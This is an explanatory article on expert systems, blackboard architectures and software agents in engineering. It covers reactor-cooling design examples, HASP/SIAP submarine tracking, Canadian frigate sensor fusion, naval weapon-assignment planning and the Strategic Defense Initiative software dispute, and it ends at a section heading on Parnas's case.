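# Expert Systems, Blackboard Systems and Autonomous Agents in Reactor Design and Missile Defence

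## What expert systems, blackboard systems and agents are

Expert systems, blackboard systems and agents are computer programs that engineers use on problems for which nobody can write down a fixed procedure in advance. An expert system takes the facts of a case and applies explicit rules that its builders learned from specialists. A blackboard system connects several specialist programs, which may include expert systems, through a shared store of partial results. An agent is given a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it. Since the 1970s engineers have tried such programs in nuclear engineering and military defence, where a wrong answer can kill people. Problems in both fields often involve more than one specialism. A reactor core has to meet the requirements of both neutron physics and heat removal, and a radar track may make sense only when compared with a flight plan.

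### Rules, facts and an inference engine

An expert system stores its rules separately from the *inference engine*, the general-purpose program that applies them. Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this", and the facts describe the case at hand. The inference engine compares the facts with the conditions of the rules, fires a rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats until no rule can add a new fact.

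Two made-up rules for a power plant are enough to show it working:

- Rule 1: if coolant pressure is falling and the pumps are running normally, then there is probably a leak.
- Rule 2: if there is probably a leak and the air in the containment building is growing more humid, then the leak is probably inside that building.

Suppose the instruments show falling pressure, normal pumps and rising humidity. Rule 2 cannot fire yet, because the facts do not yet include a leak. Rule 1 fires and adds the leak to the facts. On the next pass, rule 2 fires and places the leak inside the building. Engineers call this method of working from facts towards conclusions "forward chaining". The builder did not have to specify that rule 1 comes before rule 2, and could add a third rule about the pumps without rewriting either. The program can also list the rules that fired, so a user who doubts the conclusion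 can check the grounds for it.

The rules are not fully independent. In *Blackboard Systems*, a 1991 magazine article, Corkill gave the example of a loop written as two rules, one to advance a counter and one to stop when the counter reaches its limit. A programmer cannot design or remove either rule without affecting the other. Lalanda, of the research laboratory of the French electronics company Thomson-CSF, wrote in *Two complementary patterns to build multi-expert systems* that classical expert systems could not handle signal interpretation, process control or mobile robots. Such problems span several fields, their intermediate results need different forms of description, and no designer can fix the best order of work beforehand.

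### Specialists at a board

The blackboard model is an answer to those difficulties, and Corkill explains it with a picture. A group of human specialists sit beside a large blackboard. Someone writes the problem and the initial data on it. Each specialist watches for a point where their own training applies, then goes up and writes a contribution, which may give somebody else something to work on. The specialists need not have trained together, and they do not talk to one another directly. If several rush to the board at once, a manager decides whose turn it is. (A single piece of chalk would also settle the matter, as Corkill remarks, but in favour of the swiftest rather than the most suitable.)

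In software, a blackboard system has three parts. The *blackboard* is the shared store, which holds input data, partial solutions and sometimes rival alternatives. Builders usually divide it into regions or levels so that a module can find what it needs without searching the whole store. The blackboard also keeps contributions that are not yet useful when they arrive, since a later result may make them so.

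The *knowledge sources* are the specialist modules, which read from the blackboard and write to it. They must use a common format for whatever they share, but the programmer of one module can otherwise ignore the rest. The modules can also differ internally, so one may be a rule-based expert system, another a neural network, and another an ordinary simulation program.

The third part, the *control component*, decides which knowledge source acts next. Each knowledge source has a registered list of the kinds of change it responds to. While a knowledge source runs, the system records each change it makes to the blackboard as an event. When it finishes, the control component compares the events with the lists and draws up a set of pending activations. Each activation pairs a knowledge source with the data that triggered it, so the same knowledge source can appear several times. Each candidate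 supplies a quick, rough estimate of what it would contribute, how good the contribution would be and how much computing it would take. The control component ranks the candidates, runs the best one and repeats the cycle. Without the estimates, the control component would have to contain every knowledge source's expertise, and anyone adding a knowledge source would have to rewrite the control component.

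A blackboard system needs a separate control mechanism as well as a shared store of data. Corkill gives the counterexample of Fortran routines that pass data through a common block of memory but have no such mechanism. Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech, became the model for later blackboard systems. In *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, Nii (1986) dates it to between 1971 and 1976 and calls it the first blackboard system. A military application, the sonar system HASP, soon followed.

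### A run in five steps

For example, engineers might need a water loop that carries away 10 megawatts of heat. The water may warm by at most 20 degrees Celsius, the pipe is 200 metres long, and the pump may draw no more than 5 kilowatts. The engineers write these specifications on the blackboard.

1. The heat module reads the heat load and the temperature limit and writes the flow that the loop needs, about 120 kilograms of water a second.
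2. The flow figure triggers the pipe module. It applies a rule of thumb for the speed of the water, 3 metres a second, and writes a pipe diameter of about 23 centimetres.
3. The diameter triggers two modules at once: one that computes friction and one that prices the steel. The pricing module's own estimate puts a low value on its result while the diameter may still change, so the control component runs the friction module, which writes a pressure loss of about 60 kilopascals.
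4. The pressure loss triggers the pump module, which writes a power demand of nearly 10 kilowatts.
5. The power figure triggers a checking module, which compares it with the limit of 5 kilowatts and writes that the design breaks it.

That last entry is a change on the board, so it triggers the pipe module again. With a pipe 30 centimetres across, the water moves more slowly, friction drops, and the pump needs a little over 2 kilowatts. The pricing module can now run. No programmer set this sequence in advance. If the engineers had allowed the pump 15 kilowatts, the pipe module would not have run a second time.

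A competent engineer would do this job in a spreadsheet. Corkill admits that the small working program printed with his article does not need a blackboard either, and says the benefits of the design "do not scale down to toy problems". The program has three knowledge sources: one generates whole numbers up to 25, one squares them and one prints the squares. Its control component runs whichever activation arrived last.

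### Why engineers chose the design, and what it costs

For large enough problems, blackboard systems are attractive partly because a team can combine methods that have nothing in common. A laboratory that already has a good simulation code can use it without translating it into rules. Programmers add triggering conditions, connect the code's inputs to entries on the board and send its results back there. Different people can build and test the modules separately, and later replace a poor one without changing the others. Lalanda adds that designers often end up with two or more modules for the same sub-problem, which gives the system a fallback. Since the solution grows piece by piece, the board can hold a useful partial answer when the data are too sparse or uncertain for a complete one.

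Most of the drawbacks come from the control component. Lalanda's running example is an office robot whose control component rates the available modules by rules of thumb. For instance, a navigation routine always outranks a learning routine, and the wall-following routine outranks other kinds of navigation. The robot's performance depends on these ratings, which Lalanda says can only be set correctly by experiment, and this takes a great deal of time.

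Barbara Hayes-Roth at Stanford University developed a version in which the ratings can change. The system holds a *control plan*, a graph of steps that describes the intended behaviour without naming any particular module, and special control knowledge sources can rewrite the plan during the run. A robot fetching a book with no deadline may take a route it has not used lately in order to update its map. When an urgent request comes in, a control knowledge source replaces the plan, and the robot takes the quickest safe route. This makes the system more flexible, but the strategy, as well as the order of steps, now depends on what happens during the run. Lalanda concedes that the approach cannot guarantee a solution, because the right module may be missing. arc42's *Blackboard*, an entry in a reference collection on software architecture, gives much the same warning about blackboards in general,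 and adds that they are hard to test, inefficient and take a lot of effort to develop.

The difficulty of testing matters most for reactors and weapons. Castore described this problem at the engineering company Honeywell in the late 1980s, in *A Formal Approach to Validation and Verification for Knowledge-Based Control Systems*. Testers of ordinary control software feed it inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Castore thought this method inappropriate for most knowledge-based programs, for two reasons. First, such a program is usually best modelled as a machine that may give different outputs for the same input in the same state. Second, human experts are sometimes wrong, so nobody expects an expert system always to be right, and testers therefore lack a firm standard of correctness.

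His first reason applies more to some systems than to others. Corkill's small program prints the same squares in the same order each time it runs, but in a large system that takes in live data, the programmer does not control when events arrive, and a slight change in their timing can change which module runs next. There are then too many possible sequences to test them all. Castore proposed representing every path the control component could take as a graph and proving statements about all the paths together, for example that the system always reaches a decision and never loops forever. He published an outline of the method, without a trial on a working controller.

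Few blackboard systems had reached daily use by 1991. Lee Erman, one of the designers of Hearsay-II, had given two reasons in 1989. The design is worthwhile only for complex problems, and systems for those take a long time to field. Developers who learn to understand their problem by building a blackboard prototype can also often rebuild the program without the blackboard. Corkill accepted both reasons in part and added a shortage of commercial tools and experienced developers. He said these obstacles were disappearing, though he was a founder of a firm that sold blackboard software. If Erman was right about rebuilding, a count of blackboard systems in use may miss products that were developed with a blackboard but no longer contain one.

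### Agents

An *agent* is a program that chooses its own next action towards a set goal, often while other agents run alongside it. A knowledge source in the classic blackboard design has a condition for when it could contribute, but the control component decides whether it runs. If each module has its own loop for choosing and acting, the modules are full agents, even if they still share a blackboard. In many systems with several agents, the agents send messages directly to one another instead of sharing a blackboard.

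Writers have never kept these terms separate. Nii herself, quoted in *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems*, described a blackboard system as "a collection of intelligent agents who are gathered around a blackboard". When engineers call their system "agent-based", it is therefore worth checking whether one control component chooses the next action or the agents choose for themselves. With one control component, an inspector has one place to look for why a module ran, but the modules may have to wait their turn. Agents that choose for themselves can work in parallel, but an inspector then has to reconstruct the order of events from all of them.

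### Proposing, advising and acting

The same software carries very different risks in different jobs. The least risky job is proposing a design offline, as MABS, a program that searches for better reactor core designs, does. Engineers can take weeks to check the result and repeat the calculations with other codes before anyone builds anything, so a mistake in the program mostly wastes time, provided the other codes do not share it.

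An *advisory system* works closer to the plant and recommends actions that only a person can carry out. Corkill describes one that was in service by 1991, the Pontecello Burden Adviser, a blackboard system for a furnace that makes phosphorus. The furnace is unstable and responds to changes only after long delays. Before the adviser was installed, quality and yield varied markedly between operators, and the best operators were constantly on call. The adviser assesses the state of the furnace in real time, simulates and diagnoses it, and recommends actions. Its owner, the chemical company FMC, described the savings as significant and planned to extend the system to three more furnaces, but did not publish the costs or the return.

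In the remaining kind of use, the program itself acts on a plant or a weapon. Castore distinguished sharply between this and giving advice. A doctor who reads an expert system's diagnosis can ignore it if it looks wrong, there is little time pressure, and programmers can repair faults while the system is in use. He called that casual way of working unacceptable for software inside a flight control system or the life support of a space station. His contrast depends on the doctor having time. An operator with ten seconds to accept or reject a recommendation cannot review it as a doctor would, so in that case advising is close to acting.

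A system with a *human in the loop* cannot act until a person approves, while one with a *human on the loop* acts by itself unless a person stops it. If the person does nothing, perhaps because they are busy or have misread a screen, the first system stays idle and the second goes ahead. Neither is always safer. A reactor that must shut down within seconds cannot wait for approval, but requiring approval may prevent an interceptor from hitting a friendly aircraft, which cannot be undone.

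A system is *safety-critical* if its failure can injure or kill people. Such systems need the strictest *verification and validation*. In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification shows that "the product was built right", meaning that it conforms to its requirements, and validation shows that "the right product was built", meaning that it does what its users expect. In the cooling example, verification would establish that the program never accepts a pump above 5 kilowatts. Validation would establish whether 5 kilowatts was the right limit for the plant and whether a requirement about vibration was missing.

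Older papers on expert systems need careful reading because they use "verification" and "validation" inconsistently. Lydiard found that writers on knowledge-based systems often used the terms interchangeably, and Castore's paper swaps their meanings. Checking expert systems was also difficult in practice because, as Gilstrap pointed out in *Validation and Verification of Expert Systems*, developers often built one prototype after another without writing down any requirements to verify or validate against.

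## Blackboard systems for submarine tracking and ship defence, 1972 to 2005

ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted to monitor a whole ocean region through arrays of underwater microphones, but conventional statistical processing of so much sound looked too expensive. HASP, the sonar program that followed Hearsay-II, grew out of this problem. *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation*, a 1982 account by Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues of their own project, describes a program meant to detect, locate and classify every vessel in range, above all submarines, which were also the quietest.

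A ship's propellers, shafts and engines give off steady tones, each of which appears as a vertical line on a sonogram, a chart with frequency across the page and time down it. If only one ship is audible, an analyst can match its lines against stored signatures, and computers of the period did this with some success. When the sound of several ships arrives from the same direction, the analyst must also work out which lines belong to the same ship, which depends partly on the type of ship. A program that separates the signals before classifying them cannot use knowledge of ship types to separate them. The HASP team spent its first year, from 1972, learning that a Stanford method that systematically generated candidate answers and pruned the bad ones did not suit the task either. It then adapted the blackboard design of Hearsay-II.

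HASP ran until the autumn of 1975. People read the sonograms and described the lines to it, so it never handled raw sound. Its successor, SIAP, automated that step between 1976 and early 1980, although the sponsor required the team to use signal-processing software that another contractor had written for a different purpose.

### From a line on a chart to a ship

The blackboard in HASP/SIAP has six levels. The lowest holds line segments, each summarising five minutes of signal. Segments join into lines, and lines into harmonic sets, which are groups of tones at multiples of one fundamental frequency. A harmonic set points to a source, such as a propeller or a shaft, and sources belong to vessels. The top level is what sonar analysts call the situation board, the current picture of all the ships believed to be present.

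Knowledge sources made of if-then rules connect the levels. If a new segment resembles an earlier line whose source fell silent less than 30 minutes ago, one rule attaches the segment to that line and assigns a confidence of 0.5 to the inference that the source has come back. Another rule assigns a confidence of 0.6 to the inference that two matching harmonic sets on different channels come from the same source. The experts who supplied the rules estimated these weights, which are informal measures and not calculated probabilities.

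The published example disguises the ship classes with plant names. At 4:55 on the second day, a segment arrives that matches no existing line on the board. The rules create a new line for it, then a new harmonic set with a fundamental of 162.4, then a new source, Source-5. A knowledge source called the ratio finder compares Source-5 with Source-1, whose fundamental is 224.5, and finds a ratio that the machinery of certain ships is known to produce. The match is evidence that both noises come from the same ship, Vessel-1, and narrows down what each could be. Source-5 is now most likely the shaft of a Cherry-class vessel, and Source-1 the propeller. At the vessel level, the weights become 8.4 for Cherry, 6.9 for Iris, 6.2 for Tulip and 4.8 for Poppy.

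The program then reasons downwards. If Vessel-1 is a Cherry, the property that the article calls "dependency" should have a value of 6 for its shaft and 5 for its propeller. The board already has the shaft value but not the propeller value, so the program adds the missing value to a list of expected evidence. If later data supply it, the knowledge source that made the entry runs again, and the case for Cherry becomes stronger. The program also uses the ship's estimated course and speed to predict its position at the next interval.

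Reasoning from expectations helps when the signal is faint, but Nii and colleagues acknowledge that such programs are prone to "finding what is being looked for". HASP/SIAP has no formal measure of how far its picture is from the truth, so it relies on warning signs. Expectations that repeatedly fail suggest that a hypothesis is wrong, and a run of low-confidence guesses suggests that the analysis is stuck.

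The control component also consists of knowledge sources, arranged in tiers. A strategy module picks the part of the picture to work on. Below it, one module handles new events and another handles expected evidence, and both call the specialists. In each cycle the program first carries out any checks scheduled for that time, then looks for events that meet an expectation, then works through all the remaining events. If several specialists could deal with an event, the more specialised ones go first, on the assumption that they are more accurate.

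The program produced the picture but did not assign weapons. Analysts could call up the data and rules behind any hypothesis, but the first explanations were of little use to them. The program worked on all the ships together, one step at a time, while the analysts wanted the full case for one ship before the next, with only the important steps. The team had to write another knowledge source to select and order the material.

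### MITRE's comparison with two analysts

MITRE, a research corporation that works for the US government, compared the program with two expert sonar analysts in three experiments between December 1976 and March 1978. The first tested detection and classification on data derived from real events at sea. MITRE concluded that the program's results for this "restricted ocean scene" were comparable to an expert's. The second experiment added information from several arrays and included a scene that developed over three hours. MITRE judged that the program understood the scene as well as the first analyst and more thoroughly than the second.

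In the third experiment SIAP extracted the lines from the signal by itself. Its description of the scene was very similar to the analysts', except that it reported significantly more contacts. A later experiment traced these false contacts to the signal-processing software that the sponsor had imposed, which broke single broad lines into several narrow ones. Further rules for grouping lines almost eliminated the problem.

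MITRE's tests of HASP/SIAP are better evidence than most systems of the period have, since an outside body compared the program with professional analysts. But there were only two analysts, and the builders quote MITRE's verdicts without any count of ships found, missed or misidentified. In the article's acknowledgements, they thank the project's experts for having "their own performance then outstripped by the program", although the quoted verdicts put the program ahead of only one analyst in one experiment. The builders also estimated, without giving measurements, that their method could cut computing costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In 1982 they still wrote of deployment as a possibility, so HASP/SIAP counts as a prototype.

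### Shared stores for aircraft and frigates

MITRE later built its own shared store to find out whether a number of US Air Force expert systems for tactical planning, written by separate teams, could work together without much rewriting. *An architecture for integrating distributed and cooperating knowledge-based Air Force decision aids* describes the resulting Knowledge-Based Battle Management Testbed. Each program that joins the network declares which services it can perform. A program that needs a service requests it from the network by type, without specifying which program should provide it. All the programs share a relational database, which notifies each program of changes to the data it has registered to monitor.

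The database and the notifications closely resemble a blackboard and its triggers, although MITRE's abstract does not use the word "blackboard". The testbed carried requests and data between decision aids and made no tactical decisions. The name "decision aid" implies that an officer would choose what to do with the output. The abstract reports no results from exercises, but it lists the difficulties that integration had exposed. One of them, which applies to any shared store, is that two programs can interpret the same database entry differently.

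In Canada, the electronics company Lockheed Martin Canada and a government laboratory, the Defence Research Establishment Valcartier, set out to build a blackboard system for a warship. Macieszczak, Bergeron and colleagues (1998), in *Fast Multithreaded Agent-Blackboard Expert System*, proposed the design for the next generation of command and control systems. Shahbazian, Baril and Duquet (1999), in *Optimization of the Multi-Source Data Fusion System*, described the system's first substantial use, which was to combine reports from a patrol frigate's sensors into one set of tracks.

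Two radars and an identification receiver may all report the same aircraft, at slightly different times and positions. The software has to match each report to a track, update the position and estimate the aircraft's identity. The team split this work into small modules. It called them agents, but they are knowledge sources in the sense used here, because a central controller activates them when data of the right type appear on the blackboard. The controller links each module directly to its data types, so it doesn't have to search through lists. In the team's measurements, scheduling and activation took less than 5 per cent of processor time.

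The blackboard itself was therefore fast enough. A test with simulated targets on a 450-megahertz Pentium showed that the tracking calculations were the bottleneck. When the number of targets rose from 100 to 200, the modules' total processor time rose from 44 to 145 seconds. Most of the increase came from gating, in which the program checks whether a report could plausibly belong to a track. Doubling the targets roughly doubles both the tracks and the reports, so the number of pairs to check roughly quadruples. The test recorded about 127,000 checks with 100 targets and 499,000 with 200.

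In another benchmark, the modules needed 272 seconds of processor time to handle 200 targets over 100 seconds, which is far too slow for use at sea. The programmers cut this to 85 seconds by changing the coordinate system and replacing general matrix routines with specific ones. That is fast enough on average, but delays could still occur at the worst moment.

Shahbazian and colleagues concede that this kind of fusion needs no rule-based reasoning. They also found that most of the work was a short fixed sequence of steps, which would gain very little from sophisticated scheduling. The tracking job therefore made little use of the feature that distinguishes a blackboard from an ordinary program, which is that it chooses the next module according to the state of the problem. The team chose the design mainly so that they could later add rule-based modules for assessing threats. The software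 did not decide what to do with a track. The next step was trials with data recorded at sea. The team expected some of the algorithms to behave differently with that data, and thought this would be the most challenging part of the trials.

### The weapon assignment problem

Once a ship has reliable tracks, it has to decide which weapons to use against which threats. The standard formula for weapon assignment minimises the expected loss:

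$$\min \sum_j V_j \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of whatever threat $j$ would destroy if it got through, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that interceptor $i$ destroys threat $j$. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if interceptor $i$ is fired at threat $j$ and 0 if not, and each interceptor can be fired only once. The product is the probability that a threat survives every shot at it, if the shots succeed or fail independently.

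Take two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either of two threats. The second threat endangers something worth 6. The expected losses are:

| Assignment | First threat worth 10 | First threat worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One interceptor at each threat | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Both at the first threat | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| Both at the second threat | 10.54 | 40.54 |

If the first threat's target is rated at 10, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each threat, for an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 + 6 × 0.3 = 4.8. If someone rates that target at 40, it is better to fire both interceptors at the first threat and leave the second alone, even though the radar picture and the weapons are the same.

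A second shot at the first threat is worth more than a shot at the other only if the first threat's value is above 20. The second shot helps only if the first misses, so it saves 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, of that threat's value. A shot at the other threat saves 70 per cent of 6, which is 4.2, and 21 per cent of 20 is also 4.2. The threshold also depends on the interceptor's estimated chance of success, $p$. If $p$ were 0.9, the threshold would be 60, and one shot at each threat would be best even with a value of 40. Staff have to settle these numbers before a raid, because nobody can debate the worth of a port against that of an airfield while missiles are in flight, so an officer who approves the recommended shots is largely approving the results of those earlier choices.

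A person can compare the options for two interceptors by hand, but the number of options grows very quickly. Ten interceptors and ten threats allow ten billion assignments, and twenty of each allow about 10²⁶. A problem with this many options is not necessarily hard, because a good method may avoid checking most of them. If all the interceptors are equally good against any given threat, it is enough to assign each one in turn to the threat where it saves the most.

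That method can fail badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose two threats are each worth 10. Interceptor A has a 0.9 chance against the first and 0.8 against the second, while B has 0.8 against the first and only 0.1 against the second. The method starts with the best single shot, which is A at the first threat. B is then slightly more useful against the second threat than as a second shot at the first, and the expected loss is 10. Firing A at the second threat and B at the first reduces the loss to 4. Because the better plan doesn't use the best single shot, the program has to compare exchanges like this one, and with many weapons there are a great many of them.

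A real defence must also account for how many missiles a ship can guide at once, which ships can reach each threat, and whether a miss leaves time for another shot. Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues (2002), in *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework*, considered the problem with such constraints generally intractable for pure textbook methods. Chaib-draa, Kropf and Paquet, in *A Teamwork Test-Bed for a Decision Support System*, similarly write that the variety of components and the real-time conditions make exact optimal solutions impossible when managing a ship's resources. Designers therefore turned to approximations and simple rules.

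### Missiles, guns and decoys on one frigate

The Canadian frigate project shows what such rules looked like. A Halifax-class frigate can destroy an incoming missile with its own missiles or guns, or mislead it with jammers and with chaff, a cloud of material that reflects radar. Different crew members supervise the two kinds of weapon, and the officer in charge of air defence has to combine them. A chaff cloud sharply reduces the range of the radars that guide the frigate's missiles and gun, so chaff fired at the wrong moment can prevent a better defence.

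In *Coordinating Plans for Agents Performing AAW Hardkill and Softkill for Frigates* (2001), Blodgett, Paquet and colleagues gave each kind of weapon its own planning agent. The missile-and-gun agent has a quick method and a slow one. The quick method assigns a missile and the gun to the most dangerous threat, a missile to the next, and the short-range gun to anything that comes close enough. It ignores all other threats until one of the first two is destroyed. The slow method builds a tree of plans with separate branches for a hit and a miss, so that the ship already has a next step if a shot fails. It then tries to improve the tree by adding and removing defensive actions. To avoid getting stuck, it accepts some changes that temporarily make the plan worse, and it keeps a list of recent plans so that it does not return to them. The decoy agent has only a quick rule, which uses a jammer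 and chaff against each of the four most dangerous threats.

A coordinator merges the two plans. If chaff is already in the air, the coordinator cancels any shot in that direction or delays it until the cloud disperses. If the chaff has not been launched yet and would block a missile or gun, the coordinator delays the chaff or removes it from the plan, because missiles and guns are more likely to succeed. This method is fast, but it follows a general preference without calculating which choice would leave the ship safer in the specific situation. The coordinator then proposes the merged plan to the commander or another operator.

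Blodgett and colleagues had considered a "whiteboard", a common data space in which the two agents would refine one plan together. They rejected it because they judged, without measuring it, that the process would take too long for a ship under attack. Shahbazian and colleagues had measured a low overhead for scheduling modules, but this does not refute that judgement, since the expected delay came from repeated rounds of revision.

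According to the abstract of the 2001 paper, the coordinator reduced interference and improved the frigate's survivability, but the body of the paper reports that complete results were not yet available. The agents ran in a software test environment with a simplified, unclassified model of the weapons, so the claimed improvement is a preliminary finding about that model.

### The Johns Hopkins planners

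The Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University built a system that did go to sea. *The Prototype Area Air Defense Commander Capability* (Prosser, Dennehy and colleagues, 2002) describes the system as software for the officer who coordinates air and missile defence across a theatre of war. One part of the software plans where to station ships and land batteries, and the other supports the officer during the battle.

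The planning part starts from the joint force commander's prioritized list of places to defend. The staff adds the available units and its own estimates of the enemy's weapons. These estimates set limits on how many missiles the enemy could send at once from one area to one target, from all areas to one target, and from one area to all targets. The planner looks for positions from which the defending units could engage every missile in any attack within those limits, without any unit having to engage more missiles than it can handle.

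Whether a ship can stop every expected attack depends on the intelligence estimates. In a hypothetical case, one ship guards a port and an airfield and can engage four missiles at once. Intelligence officers estimate that the enemy can fire at most three missiles at either place and four altogether, so the ship can cover every attack they consider possible. If they raise the total to five but keep the limit of three for each place, an attack with three missiles at the port and two at the airfield would overwhelm the ship.

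Working out whether the defences can cope with a given attack is a linear programming problem, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. The planner solves hundreds of these for estimated worst cases on a server with 24 processors, and proposes positions within minutes, where the staff had needed hours or days. It gives each unit an area, and the unit's commander chooses where to sail within it. The staff can then test rival plans against randomly generated attacks in simulation, count the missiles that get through, and see why each one did. A team of 13 officers uses these tools and chooses the plan.

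During the battle, the second part ranks the 20 most threatening tracks every four seconds. An officer selects the threats to engage, and the software recommends which units should fire, updating its recommendations every second. Prosser and colleagues state that the weapon assignment tool does not decide which tracks to engage or issue orders. Firing orders can go out over the data links only when a decision-maker acts.

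Unlike the formula above, the method for choosing shots aims for the same overall probability of interception against every threat the officer has selected. With two interceptors and two threats, it would assign one to each, whether the first threat was worth 10 or 40. Values affect the choice only when the joint commander ranks the places to defend and when the officer picks the threats. This makes the software's recommendation easier to predict, but an officer who wants both interceptors on the more dangerous missile has to deselect the other.

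The laboratory installed the prototype on the command ship USS *Mount Whitney* and the cruiser USS *Shiloh*, and staff officers used it in several joint exercises. A Naval War College report on one of these exercises, in 1998, called it a "quantum leap" in tactical planning and found that the three-dimensional display left watch officers more time for decisions. Officers could evidently work with the system on a ship, but these findings are users' impressions, and nobody published a measured comparison between its plans and those of an unaided staff. In 2002 the Navy expected the first production version in fiscal year 2005.

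The related project on distributed weapons coordination studied how several ships could agree on which should fire without waiting for one commander. Shafer and colleagues sorted the schemes by who decides and what information the units exchange. In "free fire", each ship ignores the others. In "first launch", the ship that fires first announces it and the others hold back. In a central scheme, one unit models every unit's capabilities and issues the orders. Shafer and colleagues place the area commander's prototype in this group. In the "distributed engagement decision", each ship calculates how well it could engage a threat and sends this bid to the others. Every ship then runs the same algorithm on the same bids, so all should reach the same answer.

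That only works if the ships share the same air picture. If two ships give one missile two track numbers, both may fire at it, and if they merge two missiles into one track, neither may fire at the second. Shafer and colleagues therefore treat such ambiguity as a major threat to any coordination scheme. In simulations, they compared free fire, fixed sectors, first launch and a version of the bidding scheme, and called the early results "encouraging". The specification for a US Navy sensor network had included an earlier bidding design, but the Navy reduced the programme before anyone built the design.

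In this work, officers agree on rules and priorities earlier, during planning, and each ship's combat system applies them when the missiles arrive. The project is described as producing "recommended" shots but also as automating the coordination needed to carry out engagements, and it is unclear from the article who would approve each launch.

### Whether blackboards reached service

The published record for these systems does not show that armed forces use them routinely to detect and track objects, although descriptions of blackboard systems often say so without a source. HASP/SIAP was a prototype that did well against two analysts. By 1999 the Canadian tracking software had run only on simulated targets. Ten years later, the final report of a Canadian defence project on the same kind of problem, *Combat Resource Management (11bm) Applied Research Project (ARP)* (Benaskeur, 2009), still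 described the work as "investigating methods" to improve shipboard command systems. The makers of GBBopen, a toolkit for building blackboard systems, list a DARPA (formerly ARPA) programme and work for Canada's defence department among its users, but in a passage that covers research and applications together.

The area air defence planner is the system with the best evidence of use at sea, but its developers do not call it a blackboard. Several decision aids read its shared database of tracks. However, the threat ranking runs every four seconds and the weapon assignment every second, whatever the state of the problem, and Prosser and colleagues describe no control component that chooses between them. By Corkill's test, a shared store without such a component is not a blackboard system. Many warships would have blackboards if every shared track database counted as one, and this looser use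 of the word may be the source of the claim.

Other military projects of the time also fused data but were not described as blackboard systems. Wilson (2002), in *Researchers set their sights on artificial intelligence to coordinate battlefield sensors*, reported on a DARPA system that merged reports from soldiers and sensors, so that three sightings of one tank became one message. The system was due for field trials later that year, and its manager hoped for mass production around 2007.

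Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from publications. HASP was classified, and its builders described it in detail only after the project had ended. A navy could be running a blackboard tracker that no open paper mentions. Publications may also overstate the use of blackboards in finished systems, since Erman observed that developers often rebuild a finished prototype without its blackboard. The Canadian tracker would have been easy to rebuild this way because it followed a short, fixed sequence of steps.

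## The dispute over software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 to 1993

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Defense Department then created the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to study how a missile shield might work. The shield was a far larger task for military software than tracking submarines or defending a ship, and from 1985 computer scientists argued in public about whether anyone could write software for it that a government would have reason to trust.

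### Minutes to act, and hundreds of thousands of objects

SDIO appointed a panel of outside experts, the Eastport Study Group, to study the computing that battle management would need. The panel's report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), describes a missile's flight in phases. In the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, the missile is large and fragile, and its engines give off so much heat that satellites can easily find it. The missile then releases a "bus", which sends about ten reentry vehicles, each carrying a warhead, on slightly different paths, perhaps with decoys among them. In the midcourse phase, which lasts 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, these objects coast through space. Once they meet the atmosphere, light decoys and heavy warheads behave differently, but this terminal phase may last only 40 seconds. Missiles fired from submarines may have almost no midcourse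 phase.

In that time the software would have had to give warning, predict each object's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign and aim the weapons, and check whether each shot had worked. In a study for SDIO, *Innovative Science and Technology (IST) in Support of SDI BM/C3*, Balko, Albini and colleagues (1988) expected that several hundred thousand objects could be in flight within minutes of an attack.

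Much of the defence would have been out of range at any moment, because satellites in low orbits keep moving around the Earth. The Eastport panel assumed that a weapon in orbit could hit targets up to 2,000 kilometres away, a range that covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the missiles came from one place, only about 2.5 per cent of the orbiting weapons could fire at them during boost. The figure rose to about 10 per cent for a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, and simulations put it at 30 to 40 per cent during midcourse. The software would therefore have had to work out which weapons were in range as well as which targets to attack.

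The choice of targets was a huge weapon assignment problem. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988), a study that the US Congress had ordered from its own research office, gives an example of how much the choice mattered. In the example, 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 military sites, with one aimed at each of 500 sites and three at each of the other 500. The defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, it stops half the warheads. About 250 of the sites facing one warhead survive, but a site facing three survives only if all three are stopped, a one-in-eight chance, so about 312 sites survive in total. If the computers first work out where every warhead is going, the defence can cover the 500 sites that need one interceptor each and then 166 of those that need three, which saves 666 sites.

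That gain disappears if the software cannot recognise decoys. With one convincing decoy beside each warhead, every site in the first group needs two interceptors, so the same 1,000 interceptors save 500 sites. With three decoys per warhead, they save 250.

### What people proposed for artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence looked attractive because missile defence required so many quick decisions. Gozzo (1985), an Air Force captain, examined which techniques might help in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command and Control Objective*, her master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. She reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the Defense Department, whom she expected to be more willing to talk than outsiders. They favoured expert systems and other knowledge-based programs, natural language processing,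 and automatic programming, in which a computer generates a program from a specification. They thought these techniques could classify events, allocate sensors and weapons, help to maintain equipment and make the battle-management system easier to test.

Gozzo warned readers that these were opinions, not established facts. Everyone she interviewed also worked for the department running the project. The hope that testing would be easier fits poorly with Castore's view, a few years later, that the usual tests do not suit most knowledge-based programs.

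*SDI satellite autonomy using AI and Ada*, written after the Soviet Union lost two Mars probes, is a more modest proposal for a satellite that uses a blackboard system to help it recover from its own faults. The blackboard system controls a program that monitors the satellite's subsystems, and another program reconfigures them when something fails. If the satellite loses contact with Earth, it enters a survival mode and tries to restore the link. The blackboard has no part in choosing targets or firing weapons. According to the abstract, this approach would have saved the Soviet probes, but its designers had not yet written the blackboard program in Ada, the Defense Department's programming language.

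Neither Gozzo's proposal nor the satellite monitor design had been built. The Eastport panel advised SDIO that expert systems and artificial intelligence would not be enough on their own.

### Parnas's case against trusting the shield

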